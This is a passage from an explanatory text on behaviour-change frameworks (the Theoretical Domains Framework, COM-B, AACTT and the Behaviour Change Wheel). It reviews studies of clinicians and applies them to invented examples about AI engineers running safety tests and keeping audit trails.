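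Reinforcement overlaps with beliefs about consequences because people usually know what they have been rewarded or punished for. In principle, reinforcement refers to learning from experience. An engineer whose audits have twice brought complaints may start to avoid audits without thinking about why. A colleague who has only heard about the complaints may avoid audits because he believes his own would bring complaints too. When either of them talks about it, though, it will sound like a belief about consequences.

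Social influences come from other people, while role and identity concern how someone sees their own job. *Clinical Coders' Perspectives on Pressure Injury Coding in Acute Care Services* merged the two in a study of Australian hospital staff who turn patient records into standard codes, because the researchers found that the clinicians and other professionals around these staff largely shaped both. They may be right, but merging the domains can hide a useful difference. If engineers skip audits because their team lead scoffs at audits, the lead needs to stop. If they skip them because they think audits belong to the policy team, changing their job description may help more.

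Some remarks fit two domains even when the definitions are clear. *Barriers and enablers to implementing multiple stroke guideline recommendations* quotes a clinician who had thought that a treadmill would not be good for a patient: "I would have never put them anywhere near it". The researchers first coded the remark under both beliefs about capabilities and beliefs about consequences, then chose the better fit. The clinician presumably doubted the patient's capabilities, although the domain normally covers people's beliefs about their own.

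### The sorting study of 2012

Cane and colleagues wanted to find out whether experts who had never seen the framework would group the constructs in the same way. They recruited them through journals, mailing lists and conference lists. Of the 101 who asked for details, 37 completed the online sorting task. These participants had worked with theories of behaviour change for nearly ten years on average. They sorted the 112 constructs that remained after the researchers removed duplicates, with definitions that the original framework's developers had approved.

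Nineteen people did an open sort. They grouped constructs with similar meanings in up to 24 unlabelled boxes, which they could name themselves. On average they made between 13 and 14 groups. The other 18 did a closed sort, using 12 boxes labelled with the names of the 2005 domains. In both tasks people could put a construct in several boxes, and they rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 10.

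The researchers used the open sorts to calculate the distance between each pair of constructs. A pair scored 0 if a person had put both constructs in the same group and 1 if not, and the distance was the average score across all 19 people. For example, if 15 people had grouped fear with anxiety, the distance between the two constructs would be 4/19, or about 0.21.

Cluster analysis then looked for sets of constructs that lay close together. Cane and colleagues used a "fuzzy" method, in which a construct can belong partly to one cluster and partly to another. Most did not need this flexibility, since 74 of the 112 belonged more than 80% to one cluster. The researchers assigned every construct to its best cluster and compared solutions with anything from 2 to 18 clusters. Their measure of fit was the silhouette value:

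s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is a construct's average distance from the other constructs in its own cluster, and b is its average distance from those in the nearest other cluster. A value near 1 means that the construct clearly belongs in its cluster, a value of 0 means that it is equally close to both clusters, and a negative value suggests that it is in the wrong one. The solution with 13 clusters had the highest average value, 0.29.

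These clusters became 13 of the 14 domains, and the other, knowledge, came from the closed sort. Optimism became a separate domain from beliefs about capabilities, and reinforcement from beliefs about consequences. "Motivation and goals" split into intentions and goals. "Nature of the behaviours" was dropped because no cluster matched it and only one construct was placed in it in the closed sort. Cane and colleagues add that it described the behaviour to be explained, so it was not an influence in the same sense as the others.

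Cane and colleagues then assigned constructs to domains. They used the closed sort for domains that already existed in 2005 and the open sort for the four new ones, where they kept constructs with silhouette values above 0.25. They dropped 34 constructs, leaving 78. The usual count is 84 because six constructs appear in two domains. Finally, they named the four new domains based on their content and the labels participants had given their groups in the open sort.

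Many of the dropped constructs were vague, such as "mindsets" and "review", but the procedure also removed attitudes and intention, which are central to the theory of planned behaviour. People in the open sort grouped attitudes with beliefs and outcome expectancies, as one would expect, but "beliefs about consequences" was an old domain, so only the closed sort counted. The intentions domain now lists the stability of intentions and two entries for a stage model of change, but not intention itself, though anyone coding an interview would surely include it.

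### How strong is the support?

Cane and colleagues report "good support" for the 14 domains, with a silhouette value of 0.29. By the benchmarks they cite, a value above 0.70 indicates a strong structure, one below 0.50 a weak structure, and one below 0.25 little evidence of any reliable structure. The value of 0.29 therefore indicates a weak structure and is close to the 0.25 cutoff.

A construct would score about 0.29 if its average distance was 0.60 from the other members of its own cluster and 0.85 from the members of the nearest other cluster. On average, 40% of the experts would then have grouped it with a given member of its own cluster, and 15% with a given member of the other. The domains reflect a real tendency in how the experts sorted the constructs, but most experts put a typical pair from the same domain in different groups.

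Removing the worst-fitting constructs left ten clusters above the 0.25 mark, with an average of 0.47. That average is still below 0.50, and removing poor fits would be expected to raise it.

The experts also agreed little with one another. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement, was 0.22. With 19 experts, this corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.18 between two experts' sorts. The result was statistically significant, but that only means they agreed more than they would by chance. Cane and colleagues attribute the low figure to the large number of constructs and the freedom the experts had in sorting them. This is partly fair, because two experts can sort sensibly on different principles, and one may prefer broader groups than the other. But if there are many sensible ways to sort the constructs, the 14 domains are only one of them.

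Three clusters stayed below 0.25 even after the removals: memory, attention and decision processes; environmental context and resources; and behavioural regulation. The environmental cluster seems to have collected constructs that did not fit elsewhere, since it included anticipated regret, negotiation, threat and past behaviour. Knowledge did not form its own cluster. Knowledge itself went into the environmental cluster, procedural knowledge went with skills, and "schemas" (mental patterns for organising information) went with memory.

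Cane and colleagues kept all four domains because of the closed sort. When people saw a box labelled "knowledge", they put three knowledge constructs in it, with an average confidence above 6 out of 10 for each. They also put suitable constructs in the other three domains when they could see the labels. But one of the knowledge constructs is itself called "knowledge", and the constructs people put in the box for memory, attention and decision processes included "memory", "attention" and "decision making". Matching words like these is easy, so it is weak evidence that the domain is needed. The statistical test was also lenient, because a construct belonged to a domain if its average confidence rating was significantly above zero, and ratings could not go below zero.

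They also suggest that the knowledge cluster is missing because knowledge explains little of the variation in behaviours such as smoking and exercise. This does not fit the task, because the experts were sorting constructs by meaning, and a construct can have a clear meaning without predicting anything. A better reason to keep the domain is that some practitioners do lack knowledge, and an interviewer who never asks about it will miss them.

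The study gave other domains more support. For emotion, the open and closed sorts produced the same seven constructs, including fear, stress and burn-out. The closed sort also shows that experts can often use the labels as intended, which matters when coding interviews. The study supports the 14 domains as a workable checklist, but not the idea that experts would arrive at the same divisions themselves. It also could not show whether anything was missing from the 2005 list, because participants could not add constructs. A later review found 83 theories of behaviour and behaviour change, compared with the 33 behind the TDF.

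### Twelve domains or fourteen?

To test the 14 domains, Huijg and colleagues asked 19 academics to match 79 questionnaire items to them. Each academic could match an item to up to three domains and rated their confidence in each match. Of the 79 items, 32 measured only the domain they were meant for. These covered 11 of the 14 domains, all except reinforcement, goals and behavioural regulation.

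The failures match the confusions described above. The academics classified "I feel like I am making a difference", a reinforcement item, as a belief about consequences. They split items about having a clear plan among intentions, goals and behavioural regulation. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored 0.75 for intentions and 0.11 for goals.

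Even the figure of 11 overstates the coverage, because the items for two of those domains are narrow. The two remaining items for environmental context are about the socio-political context, such as funding from insurers or government, and don't cover time or equipment at work. The two for emotion cover general mood in the past two weeks, so they would not detect an engineer's dread of one particular report.

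Huijg and colleagues acknowledge that some items may have been badly written, but also suspect that the three failed domains overlap too much with others. They suggest that the 12-domain version might suit questionnaires better. Going back to it would recombine reinforcement with beliefs about consequences, and goals with intentions. But it would not help with behavioural regulation, which is in both versions, and it would lose optimism as a separate domain, even though two optimism items passed. Merging the two overlapping pairs in the 2012 version would also leave 12 domains, but they would differ from those in the earlier version.

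The next study gave mixed support for the older version. In *Measuring determinants of implementation behavior*, Huijg, Gebhardt and colleagues (2014) started from the 12 domains and analysed answers from 270 physical therapists who ran exercise programmes for patients. They checked whether answers to items from the same domain correlated, moved items that fitted better in another domain, and ended up with 18 domains. Optimism again separated from beliefs about capabilities, and items about priorities, now labelled goals, separated from intentions. Both splits match the 2012 version. Reinforcement stayed with beliefs about consequences, as in 2005, and "nature of the behaviours" remained a domain, covering habit and memory.

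The researchers split environmental context into five domains: the programme itself, the organisation, the patients, the socio-political context, and the support offered for putting the programme into practice. The 18 domains explained 63% of the variation in answers, compared with 48% for the original 12. Some of that increase is automatic, because adding domains nearly always increases the variation explained. The researchers also revised the domains and tested them on the same 270 people, so the figure might differ in another group.

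Two domains can be strongly correlated and still be distinct. Among the therapists, skills and professional role correlated at 0.86 after correction for measurement error, possibly because those who know how to run a programme also tend to see it as part of their job. But not knowing how to run it and not seeing it as part of the job are different reasons for not running it, and an intervention designer would want to know which applies.

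Researchers have not settled on one version. *Theory-based predictors of prescribing behaviour for neurodegenerative diseases*, a recent survey of European health professionals, used the 14 domains. *Using a theory informed approach to design, execute, and evaluate implementation strategies*, a study of genetic screening in Australia, combined the two versions into 15 domains, with "motivation and goals" alongside "intentions". The choice matters little in interviews, as long as the questions cover everything on both lists, including habit. It matters more in a questionnaire that scores each domain separately, because a score for goals is hard to interpret if the items also measure intentions.

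### A list without arrows

Neither version states how one domain affects another, which Francis, O'Connor and Curran (2012), in *Theories of behaviour change synthesised into a set of theoretical groupings*, count as a limitation. The TDF kept most of the components of the theories it drew on but left out the links between them. In the theory of planned behaviour, for instance, people's attitudes, their sense of what others expect and their sense of control all shape their intention, which then leads to action. The 1991 consensus listed three conditions for action, along with five other factors that strengthened or weakened the intention.

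Counting how often engineers mention each domain in interviews would not show a manager which domains influence the others. Suppose an engineer says that she doubts she could interpret an audit, that her team lead thinks audits are a waste of time, and that she is not going to run one. The TDF places these remarks side by side, under beliefs about capabilities, social influences and intentions. According to the theory of planned behaviour, the first two probably explain the third, so urging her to make a firmer decision would achieve little.

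COM-B supplies some of the missing structure, since capability and opportunity can both influence motivation. But six of the 14 domains fall under reflective motivation, and COM-B doesn't specify how those six influence one another. An investigator needs a specific theory or an experiment to work that out. Francis and colleagues also warn that people without training in behavioural theory may apply the domains superficially, and suggest that teams using the TDF for the first time include a health psychologist.

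## Finding the barriers: naming the behaviour, interviews and questionnaires

Investigators need to identify the behaviour they are studying before they can sort the barriers to it into domains. Atkins and colleagues put this step first in their 2017 guide, which grew out of a three-day meeting of experienced TDF users in 2012. Investigators then decide whom to ask, write the questions, collect the answers and code them.

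### From a vague aim to an observable action

"Take safety seriously" is as vague an aim as "managing diabetes according to guidelines". An engineer may believe she already does this, but she could probably explain why she didn't run a particular test last Thursday.

In *Action, actor, context, target, time (AACTT)*, Presseau, McCleary and colleagues (2019) propose five details that together specify a behaviour. The table shows their clinical example and an invented engineering example about adversarial tests, which are deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave.

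| Element | What to state | Clinical example | Engineering example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Something a person does that others could observe | Raises the dose of a blood-pressure drug | Runs the adversarial tests and files the results |
| Actor | Who does it, or should | The family doctor | The engineer who trained the model |
| Context | The physical, social or emotional setting | At the annual diabetes review | On the team's test server, while preparing a release |
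| Target | For whom, or with whom, the actor does it | A patient with type 2 diabetes | The people who will use the model |
| Time | When, how often or for how long | When blood pressure is above 140/80 despite earlier treatment | After the last training run and before the release |

In AACTT, "target" means the person who benefits or takes part, whereas "target behaviour" means everything in the column. The elements can also overlap. Presseau and colleagues treat the annual review as the context in this example and as the time in another. This matters little as long as the detail appears somewhere.

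AACTT adds one element, the actor, to TACT, an older scheme from social psychology. TACT goes back to the discovery that people's attitudes often failed to predict what they did. The psychologist Fishbein argued that researchers should measure attitudes to an action, such as voting for a party, instead of attitudes to the party itself. TACT could leave out the actor because researchers assumed that people were acting for themselves.

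That assumption fails in a clinic. If the instruction is to record a blood pressure reading for people with diabetes, it is unclear whether the doctor or the nurse should do it, and each may leave it to the other. The instruction also covers several actions, including taking the reading, opening the patient's record and entering the figure. "We test our models before release" also leaves unclear who does the testing and what actions it involves.

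Naming the actor can also reveal other people whose behaviour matters. For clinicians to clean their hands, senior managers have to set a policy, middle managers have to buy the gel, and maintenance staff have to refill the dispensers. In AACTT terms, each person's target is the next person in the chain. An engineer who says the test server is always busy may be describing a decision by whoever allocates the servers, and that person's behaviour might be the one to change.

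Researchers often leave these details out. Presseau and colleagues cite a review of 67 reports on changing the behaviour of health professionals. The action was clear in 69% of the reports, but only five reports gave all four elements of TACT. People who do the work can often supply what is missing. *AACTT-InG* (Guccione, Klaic and Peters, 2025) describes an interview guide for drawing out the five elements of AACTT one by one.

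Most aims involve more than one behaviour. A GP could do more than ten things to improve diabetes control, for example. Atkins and colleagues advise starting with one or two behaviours, considering how easily each could change, how much it contributes to the aim, how it affects related behaviours, and how easy it is to measure. These criteria can conflict. Attendance at a safety course is easy to change and to count, but it may do little to make any model safer.

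They also recommend naming the desired behaviour instead of the unwanted one. For sore throats, that would be "GPs advise patients to take painkillers and drink plenty of fluids" rather than "GPs prescribe antibiotics". Because interviews are expensive, they want good evidence beforehand that the new behaviour would be beneficial. If engineers skip a test, for example, it makes sense to check that the test is useful before studying why they skip it.

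### Audit trails in AI companies

A behavioural scientist has published a worked example that applies the question "who needs to do what differently?" to companies that develop AI. The example is about audit trails, which are records a company keeps so that an independent auditor can examine how it developed a system. The company might record who could be at risk from intended and unintended uses of the product, or where the training data came from and what permissions cover it.

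In the example, a respected non-profit with limited resources wants to make companies' work easier to check. After comparing possible audiences and behaviours, it chooses machine-learning teams in medium-sized AI companies as the "who" and documenting their development process as the "what". There are at least tens of such companies, which suits methods that look for influences common to many people.

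The non-profit then studies the teams through interviews, surveys or observation and sorts the results into three groups that correspond to capability, opportunity and motivation. The findings are invented, to show what such research might turn up:

- **Awareness and ability:** teams know about audit trails in other industries but have never used them in machine learning.
- **Social and physical context:** most teams use customers' data, so detailed records could breach privacy rules. Releases are so rapid and chaotic that even internal documentation falls behind.
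- **Motivation:** some teams like the idea of showing that they are responsible, which would help them to recruit. Others think small companies already face too much regulation.

Next, the non-profit asks which interventions it could carry out, which would work, and which could spread to more companies. It can't fine anyone. It could help develop documentation software, but that might achieve little in companies without good documentation practices. A prize for the best audit trail would be easy to offer widely, but it might not influence companies that don't expect to win. The non-profit would therefore pilot its choice before relying on it.

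The example shows how the question narrows a broad aim, but "document the development process" is still too loose by the standards of AACTT. It makes a whole team responsible, so each member can leave the work to someone else. It also sets no time, so a team could write everything up shortly before the auditor arrives, much as one team that Nahar and colleagues observed filled in its templates afterwards. A tighter version would be "the engineer who adds a dataset to a project records its source and permissions before training a model on it".

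The worry about privacy is also harder to classify than the example suggests. If the rules forbid such records, the teams lack opportunity, but if the teams have misread the rules, they have a mistaken belief about consequences. The teams would voice the same worry in both cases, so somebody has to check the rules. One intervention in the example, publishing case studies of companies that keep audit trails without breaking privacy law, would help only in the second case.

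### Interviewing by domain

Atkins and colleagues recommend interviews when little is known about a problem, because an interviewer can follow up unexpected answers. A survey is more useful once the likely barriers are known and the investigator wants to find out how common they are or which predict behaviour.

The most important people to interview are those who should perform the behaviour, though managers and colleagues can add another view. A common rule for sample size is to conduct ten interviews, then continue until three in a row yield no new ideas. To compare two groups, such as engineers and team leads, the investigator applies the rule to each group separately.

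The ten should be as varied as possible. Atkins and colleagues describe a study of a treatment to prevent infections in intensive care, in which researchers chose clinicians who differed in years of experience, size of unit, type of hospital, and whether they already used the treatment. Including both users and non-users is especially useful because it lets researchers see which barriers only non-users face and which both groups share.

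The interviewer usually prepares an open question for each domain, with follow-up prompts. For instance, after asking how confident someone is about running the tests, the interviewer might ask what has made them confident. The order of the domains doesn't matter, so the conversation can follow whatever the person brings up. Leaving out a domain is riskier, because researchers then have no answers about it to code. An individual interview typically lasts 25 to 45 minutes.

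When time is short, researchers can use COM-B to choose which TDF domains to ask about. Researchers in California had 45 to 60 minutes with each group of doctors or nurses to discuss why some doctors find more precancerous growths during colonoscopies than others. They first asked about capability, opportunity and motivation in general, then asked about the TDF domains only within the components that seemed relevant. This saves time but relies heavily on the first answers. If participants said that ability was not the problem, the researchers would not ask them about forgetting, which also falls under capability.

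Two researchers then read the transcripts and assign each remark to a domain, following written rules that they refine as they go. If a remark fits two domains and they can't agree on one, they assign it to both. If it fits none, it usually concerns some other behaviour, but it may show that the framework has missed something.

To check that the coding does not depend on who does it, researchers often calculate kappa, which corrects the coders' agreement for chance:

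κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Atkins and colleagues accept either a kappa above 0.6 or simple agreement above 60%, but the second standard is much too easy to meet for a domain that rarely comes up. Suppose one coder assigns 15 of 100 remarks to emotion and the other assigns 15 different ones. They agree on the 70 remarks that neither assigned to emotion, which gives 70% agreement, although they never agreed that any remark was about emotion. Chance agreement would be 74.5%, so kappa is about −0.18.

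Researchers next group similar remarks under a belief statement, a sentence that captures what the remarks have in common. In one study, doctors said that "guidelines are just guidelines" and "guidelines are not gospel", and the researchers grouped both under "I can make my decision outside the guidelines". Researchers count each belief once per interview, however often the person repeats it. Atkins and colleagues advise against such counts for group discussions, where people may nod instead of speaking, or agree because others do.

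Finally, the researchers judge which domains matter by looking for beliefs that many people express, beliefs that conflict, and beliefs likely to have a strong effect on the behaviour. The whole process takes about a year, although some groups finish in a few months.

### From 459 remarks to seven domains

*Anesthesiologists' and surgeons' perceptions about routine pre-operative testing in low-risk patients* (Patey, Islam and colleagues, 2012), a Canadian study, shows how these steps work in practice. The researchers wanted to know why doctors order chest X-rays and electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) for healthy patients before minor operations. Two randomised trials had found no benefit from such routine testing, but the share of patients who had one or both tests before low-risk procedures ranged from under 1% to 98% across 50 Ontario hospitals.

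Patey and colleagues planned to interview only anaesthesiologists, the specialists mainly responsible for ordering these tests. After six interviews, they realised that surgeons strongly influenced the ordering, so they added surgeons. In all, they interviewed 11 anaesthesiologists and five surgeons, and they asked interviewees to suggest anaesthesiologists who disagreed with them. Two researchers coded 459 remarks into the 12 domains of the 2005 version, with a kappa of 0.84. The table gives some of the results, in order of frequency.

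| What a doctor said | Belief statement | Domain | Interviews (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is dead easy to order tests" | Ordering tests is very easy for me | Beliefs about capabilities | 16 |
| "it's going to save us money" | Fewer routine tests would save money | Beliefs about consequences | 11 |
| "nobody would care" | Fewer tests would make little or no difference to outcomes | Beliefs about consequences | 10 |
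| "that's the worst thing that can happen" | Fewer tests could delay or cancel an operation | Beliefs about consequences | 9 |
| "it's almost impossible to cancel" | Cancelling is difficult because the tests are usually done before I see the patient | Beliefs about capabilities | 7 |
| "Very easy" | Cancelling tests, or not ordering them, is easy for me | Beliefs about capabilities | 7 |
| "I can't cancel someone else's order" | I can't cancel another doctor's tests | Beliefs about capabilities | 2 |

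Patey and colleagues named the inability to cancel a colleague's tests as one of their key findings, although ranking by frequency alone would put it last and the ease of ordering first. They also found it under social influences, and it would directly explain why an unnecessary test goes ahead. The doctors disagreed about whether cancelling was easy, which suggests that some of them face an obstacle that others don't.

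Patey and colleagues kept seven of the 12 domains, including social influences, professional role and beliefs about consequences, and set aside five, including knowledge and skills. The interviews suggest that doctors were often ordering tests for one another. Anaesthesiologists ordered them in case the colleague on duty that day wanted them, and surgeons ordered what they thought anaesthesiologists might need. Yet in eight of the 16 interviews, doctors said they didn't need an ECG or a chest X-ray to do their own job. If they are right, some of these tests may serve nobody, like the antibiotics that Indian providers gave to please parents who did not want them.

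Patey and colleagues interviewed only five surgeons, although surgeons had ordered 80% of the tests that broke the local rules at one Ottawa hospital. Five interviews are enough to show that surgeons have a part in the problem, but too few to show what surgeons in general believe.

### Six questions for six components

Interviews take too long for a manager who wants to compare 40 teams. Keyworth, Epton and colleagues (2020), in *Acceptability, reliability, and validity of a brief measure*, developed a questionnaire with one question for each COM-B component. They found seven earlier COM-B questionnaires, with between 10 and 194 questions, and only two had been tested for reliability or validity.

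Their main test involved 1,387 health professionals in the UK's National Health Service, and the behaviour was using ordinary appointments to help patients change their habits. The professionals rated their physical and social opportunity from 0 to 100 and the other four components from 0 to 10. They could also answer "don't know".

A reliable question should get a similar answer a month later if nothing has changed. To check this, Keyworth and colleagues used the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when everybody gives the same answer twice and near 0 when one person's two answers differ as much as answers from two different people. Between 94 and 127 people answered each question both times.

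| Component | Intraclass correlation after one month | "Don't know" at first survey |
|---|---|---|
| Physical capability | 0.61 | 11% |
| Psychological capability | 0.67 | 11% |
| Physical opportunity | 0.55 | 21% |
| Social opportunity | 0.71 | 23% |
| Reflective motivation | 0.83 | 14% |
| Automatic motivation | 0.83 | 10% |

By the paper's benchmarks, the motivation questions did excellently and the others fairly well. But individuals' answers to the opportunity questions were very unstable. The range that should contain 95% of the changes in physical opportunity ran from −68 to +84 on a 100-point scale. Some of this may be real change, since a clinic can be much busier one month than the next. Either way, a team lead couldn't tell from one engineer's two answers whether an intervention had given that engineer more time.

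More than 15% of people chose the highest possible score on each of the two capability questions, which is the usual sign that a question can't distinguish between people at the top or detect improvement. The scores are also self-ratings, so the people who chose the highest score may have been less capable than they reported.

Keyworth and colleagues suggest either removing the "don't know" option or asking a follow-up question. The follow-up seems better, because it is useful to learn that an engineer doesn't know whether her colleagues would support her in delaying a release, and making her choose a number would hide that.

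The questionnaire separates the three main parts of COM-B reasonably well. A model with three related factors fitted the answers much better than a model with one, and capability and motivation correlated at 0.73. They had been almost indistinguishable in the Australian surveys of exercise and diet, which combined many existing scales.

As for validity, each component predicted how often the professionals said they delivered this kind of help. Each component, combined with age, gender, ethnicity and profession, explained between 21% and 39% of the variation. The abstract gives a maximum of 47%, but no figure in the paper's tables is that high. The professionals rated their motivation and their behaviour in the same survey, so anyone inclined to present themselves well could have rated both too highly.

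Six questions, one for each COM-B component, are enough for a rough first sort of the barriers. If 40 teams rate their physical opportunity far below the other components, a manager knows where to start asking. But the manager can't tell from the score whether the problem is the schedule, the server or the tool. And because each component has only one question, the manager can't check whether different wordings would give the same result.

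### A questionnaire that did not hold together

Researchers using questionnaires based on the TDF usually ask several questions about each domain and combine the answers into a score. For example, staff at three British hospitals answered a 34-item questionnaire about the safe use of feeding tubes. From the answers, the researchers identified social influences, environmental context, skills and emotion as the most influential domains, then explored these in more detail in group discussions.

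Combining answers into a score only makes sense if the questions measure the same thing. Researchers usually check this with Cronbach's alpha, which depends on how strongly the answers correlate and on how many questions there are. In its standardised form, with k questions and an average correlation of r between them, it is:

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The average correlation between questions (r) and alpha are both high if people who agree with one question tend to agree with the others, and both near 0 if the answers are unrelated. Adding questions also raises alpha. When r is 0.2, three questions give an alpha of 0.43 and ten give 0.71, so a long questionnaire can reach the usual threshold of 0.7 even when the answers to its questions are only weakly correlated.

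Manikam, Hoy and colleagues (2015), in *What drives junior doctors to use clinical practice guidelines?*, tried to measure 11 domains among newly qualified doctors in England and Wales. They invited 13,138 doctors, and about 1,700 replied. The survey had 39 questions, between three and four per domain. Roughly half were worded in favour of guidelines and half against.

| Domain | Cronbach's alpha |
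|---|---|
| Social/professional role and identity | .713 |
| Motivation and goals | .698 |
| Environmental context and resources | .578 |
| Behavioural regulation | .559 |
| Beliefs about consequences | .481 |
| Beliefs about capabilities | .430 |
| Memory, attention and decision processes | .423 |
| Social influences | .350 |
| Knowledge | .316 |
| Skills | .295 |
| Emotion | .185 |

Only professional role reached an alpha of 0.7. With three questions, its alpha of .713 would mean an average correlation of about 0.45 between answers, and emotion's .185 would mean about 0.07. A doctor's answer to one emotion question would therefore be almost no help in predicting the answer to another.

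Two of the survey's questions suggest why. About 77% of the doctors said they would feel guilty if a patient's care suffered because they hadn't followed a guideline, while 44% said they were scared of colleagues' reactions if they followed a guideline instead of senior advice. The same doctor can easily feel both the guilt, which encourages following the guideline, and the fear, which discourages it. If both questions counted towards the emotion domain, as seems likely, adding the answers together would give a meaningless score, even though each answer is informative separately.

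A low alpha is a reason to distrust the total score, but not necessarily the individual questions. Alpha assumes that the questions are interchangeable ways of measuring one thing, which is plausible for self-confidence but not for environmental context. For example, a team can have plenty of time but no server. An investigator who only wants to find barriers can read the answers to such questions one by one.

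The behaviour was also much too broad. Manikam and colleagues asked about using clinical guidelines in general, across all specialties. A doctor who follows the guideline on asthma and ignores the one on back pain has no single answer. The researchers partly recognise this, noting that other studies had applied the TDF to a defined guideline in one professional group. Both of their pilot surveys, with 19 doctors each, had already produced low alphas, but the researchers went ahead, hoping a larger sample would help.

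When it didn't, they used factor analysis, a method that groups questions by how people answer them, to look for better scales and found five: confidence, familiarity, commitment and duty, time, and perceived benefits. The alphas ranged from .58 to .79, and only commitment and duty scored above .7. The five scales left out 11 of the 39 questions. Two scales had only positively worded questions, and nearly all the questions in the time scale were negatively worded, so some of the grouping may reflect how readily doctors agree with statements rather than what they think about guidelines.

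The new scales explained 15% of the variation in how often doctors said they used guidelines. The response rate was 13%, so this result may not apply to those who didn't reply. Manikam and colleagues advise checking that the TDF works for a particular group before relying on it. They recommend starting from the questionnaire by Huijg and colleagues, although the earlier study showed that it lacks sound items for three domains.

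### Where a diagnosis goes wrong

Interviews and questionnaires both depend on people knowing why they act as they do and being willing to say. Atkins and colleagues warn that people tend to blame failures on their circumstances or on others rather than on their own ability or effort. An engineer who finds the test results confusing may well say that she has no time, especially if her manager will read the answer. A diagnosis based on such answers will understate problems with capability and overstate problems with opportunity.

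Taking practitioners' denials at face value is also risky. In a study of blood transfusion, ten intensive care doctors consistently said that emotion did not affect their decisions, and the researchers concluded that the emotion domain was irrelevant. The doctors may have been right, but fear of a patient's death could influence a decision without the doctor noticing, and a doctor who did notice might not want to admit it.

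People also say little about what they do automatically. An engineer who always goes straight from the accuracy test to the release may not remember deciding to skip anything, so she will look for a reason if asked why. Presseau and colleagues think questions that mention the place and time may get more valid answers about such behaviour. "What did you do after the accuracy test on Thursday?" should work better than "What stops you from testing for safety?" Habit is also easy to miss because the current TDF has no clear place for it.

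Frequency can also mislead, because it partly depends on what the interviewer asks. In the Ontario study, 11 doctors said they were confident about assessing low-risk patients without routine tests, but the transcripts show that at least one of them was answering a direct question about this. A belief that people volunteer may deserve more weight than one they confirm when asked, but both add equally to the count. Some domains are also easier to talk about. In the study of infection prevention in intensive care, more of the beliefs expressed by the 141 clinicians interviewed concerned consequences than any other domain. This doesn't prove that consequences had the most influence on what they did, because doctors are used to discussing the risks and benefits of a treatment.

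Interviewers can better judge a barrier's importance by asking what would have changed a particular decision. If an engineer says she didn't run the tests because the server was busy, the interviewer can ask whether she would have run them on an idle server. If she says no, there is little reason to start by buying another server. If she says yes, she may still be wrong.

Coding can also hide things. Researchers who try to fill all 14 domains will usually succeed, since almost any remark about work could count as environmental context, but they lose whatever links several remarks. For example, three engineers might mention a missed deadline, an angry customer and a colleague who left, all results of the same failed release. Coders would put these remarks in separate domains, and nobody would learn that the team stopped running the tests after that release.

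Atkins and colleagues therefore allow researchers to find themes in the interviews first and relate them to domains afterwards. They also recommend a separate code for background information that doesn't concern the target behaviour. A review of 32 studies on diabetes care in general practice coded the findings to the TDF but added other themes where necessary.

People's accounts can be wrong, so Atkins and colleagues recommend comparing them with other evidence. In a project on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, researchers interviewed the care team, watched staff on the wards and read the hospital's protocols. Observation can reveal a habit or a missing piece of equipment that nobody mentions, but it can't replace interviews, because an observer can't see what people believe and people may behave differently when watched.

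Routine records avoid that last problem and cost little to collect. Hospitals have records of prescriptions and test orders, and software teams have logs of which tests ran, when, and on which version of a model. Presseau and colleagues caution that such data rarely match the specified behaviour exactly. For example, a log may show that the adversarial tests ran but not that anyone looked at the results. It may also include tests started by a scheduled program rather than an engineer.

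Logs are most useful for checking particular claims. Suppose engineers say the tests take a whole day, but the log shows that they finish in 40 minutes. The engineers may still be sincere, because they could be counting time spent waiting for the server (a shortage of resources) or trying to understand the results (a lack of skill). An interviewer can bring the log to a second conversation and ask what takes up the rest of the day.

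## From barrier to intervention: the Behaviour Change Wheel

Once investigators know why practitioners don't do something, someone has to choose an intervention. Atkins and Michie (2015) write in *Designing interventions to change eating behaviours* that many designers follow a principle that Martin Eccles, a professor of clinical effectiveness, named "it seemed like a good idea at the time". The Behaviour Change Wheel (BCW) is a more orderly way to get from a barrier to a type of intervention, then to a policy that could bring the intervention about, and finally to specific techniques.

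In the 2011 example of smoking advice, one barrier was that nothing in the consultation prompts a GP to advise a smoker to quit.

### Nineteen frameworks and three criteria

Michie and colleagues searched databases and found 1,267 articles, of which eight described a usable framework for classifying interventions. Experts in behaviour change suggested 17 more articles, and 11 of those qualified. The researchers judged the resulting 19 frameworks on three criteria:

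- **Comprehensiveness:** the framework should apply to every intervention that anyone has developed or could develop.
- **Coherence:** its categories should all be the same kind of thing and about equally specific.
- **Link to a model of behaviour:** its categories should connect to an account of what produces behaviour.

To illustrate incoherence, they quote Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary classification of animals, which includes "suckling pigs", "stray dogs" and "those that have just broken a flower vase". They see a similar problem in MINDSPACE, an influential checklist for British policymakers. It lists the messenger who delivers an intervention alongside the ego of the person who receives it, and also includes policy strategies such as defaults. None of the 19 frameworks was comprehensive, three were coherent, and seven were explicitly linked to a model of behaviour.

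Michie and colleagues pooled the frameworks' categories, sharpened the definitions and arrived at nine intervention functions and seven policy categories. The new framework met all three criteria, but this is weak evidence in its favour, because the same people chose the criteria, rated the older frameworks and built the new one. The BCW also passed the test of comprehensiveness easily, because the test in practice required only that a framework cover every function and policy in the 19 older ones, and the BCW was made by combining them. It could still lack something absent from all 19. Michie and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect a better classification to replace theirs eventually.

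### Nine ways an intervention can work

Michie and colleagues chose the word "function" because one intervention can do several things. A doctor's brief advice to drink less may inform the patient, persuade them and support them in cutting down, so labelling it only as education would leave out the persuasion and support.

The table gives the nine functions, with examples of how each could get GPs to advise smokers. The on-screen prompt comes from the 2011 paper, and the other examples are invented.

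| Function | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Increasing knowledge or understanding | Explain to doctors what brief advice can achieve |
| Persuasion | Using communication to stir feelings or stimulate action | Show doctors a film about a patient who quit after such advice |
| Incentivisation | Creating an expectation of reward | Pay the practice for each smoker advised |
| Coercion | Creating an expectation of punishment or cost | Publish the names of practices that rarely give advice |
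| Training | Imparting skills | Have doctors rehearse the conversation with an actor |
| Restriction | Using rules to limit the opportunity for a behaviour or its competitors | Forbid practices to fill time set aside for advice with other appointments |
| Environmental restructuring | Changing the physical or social surroundings | Put a prompt on the doctor's screen |
| Modelling | Providing an example to aspire to or imitate | Let new doctors watch a respected colleague give the advice |
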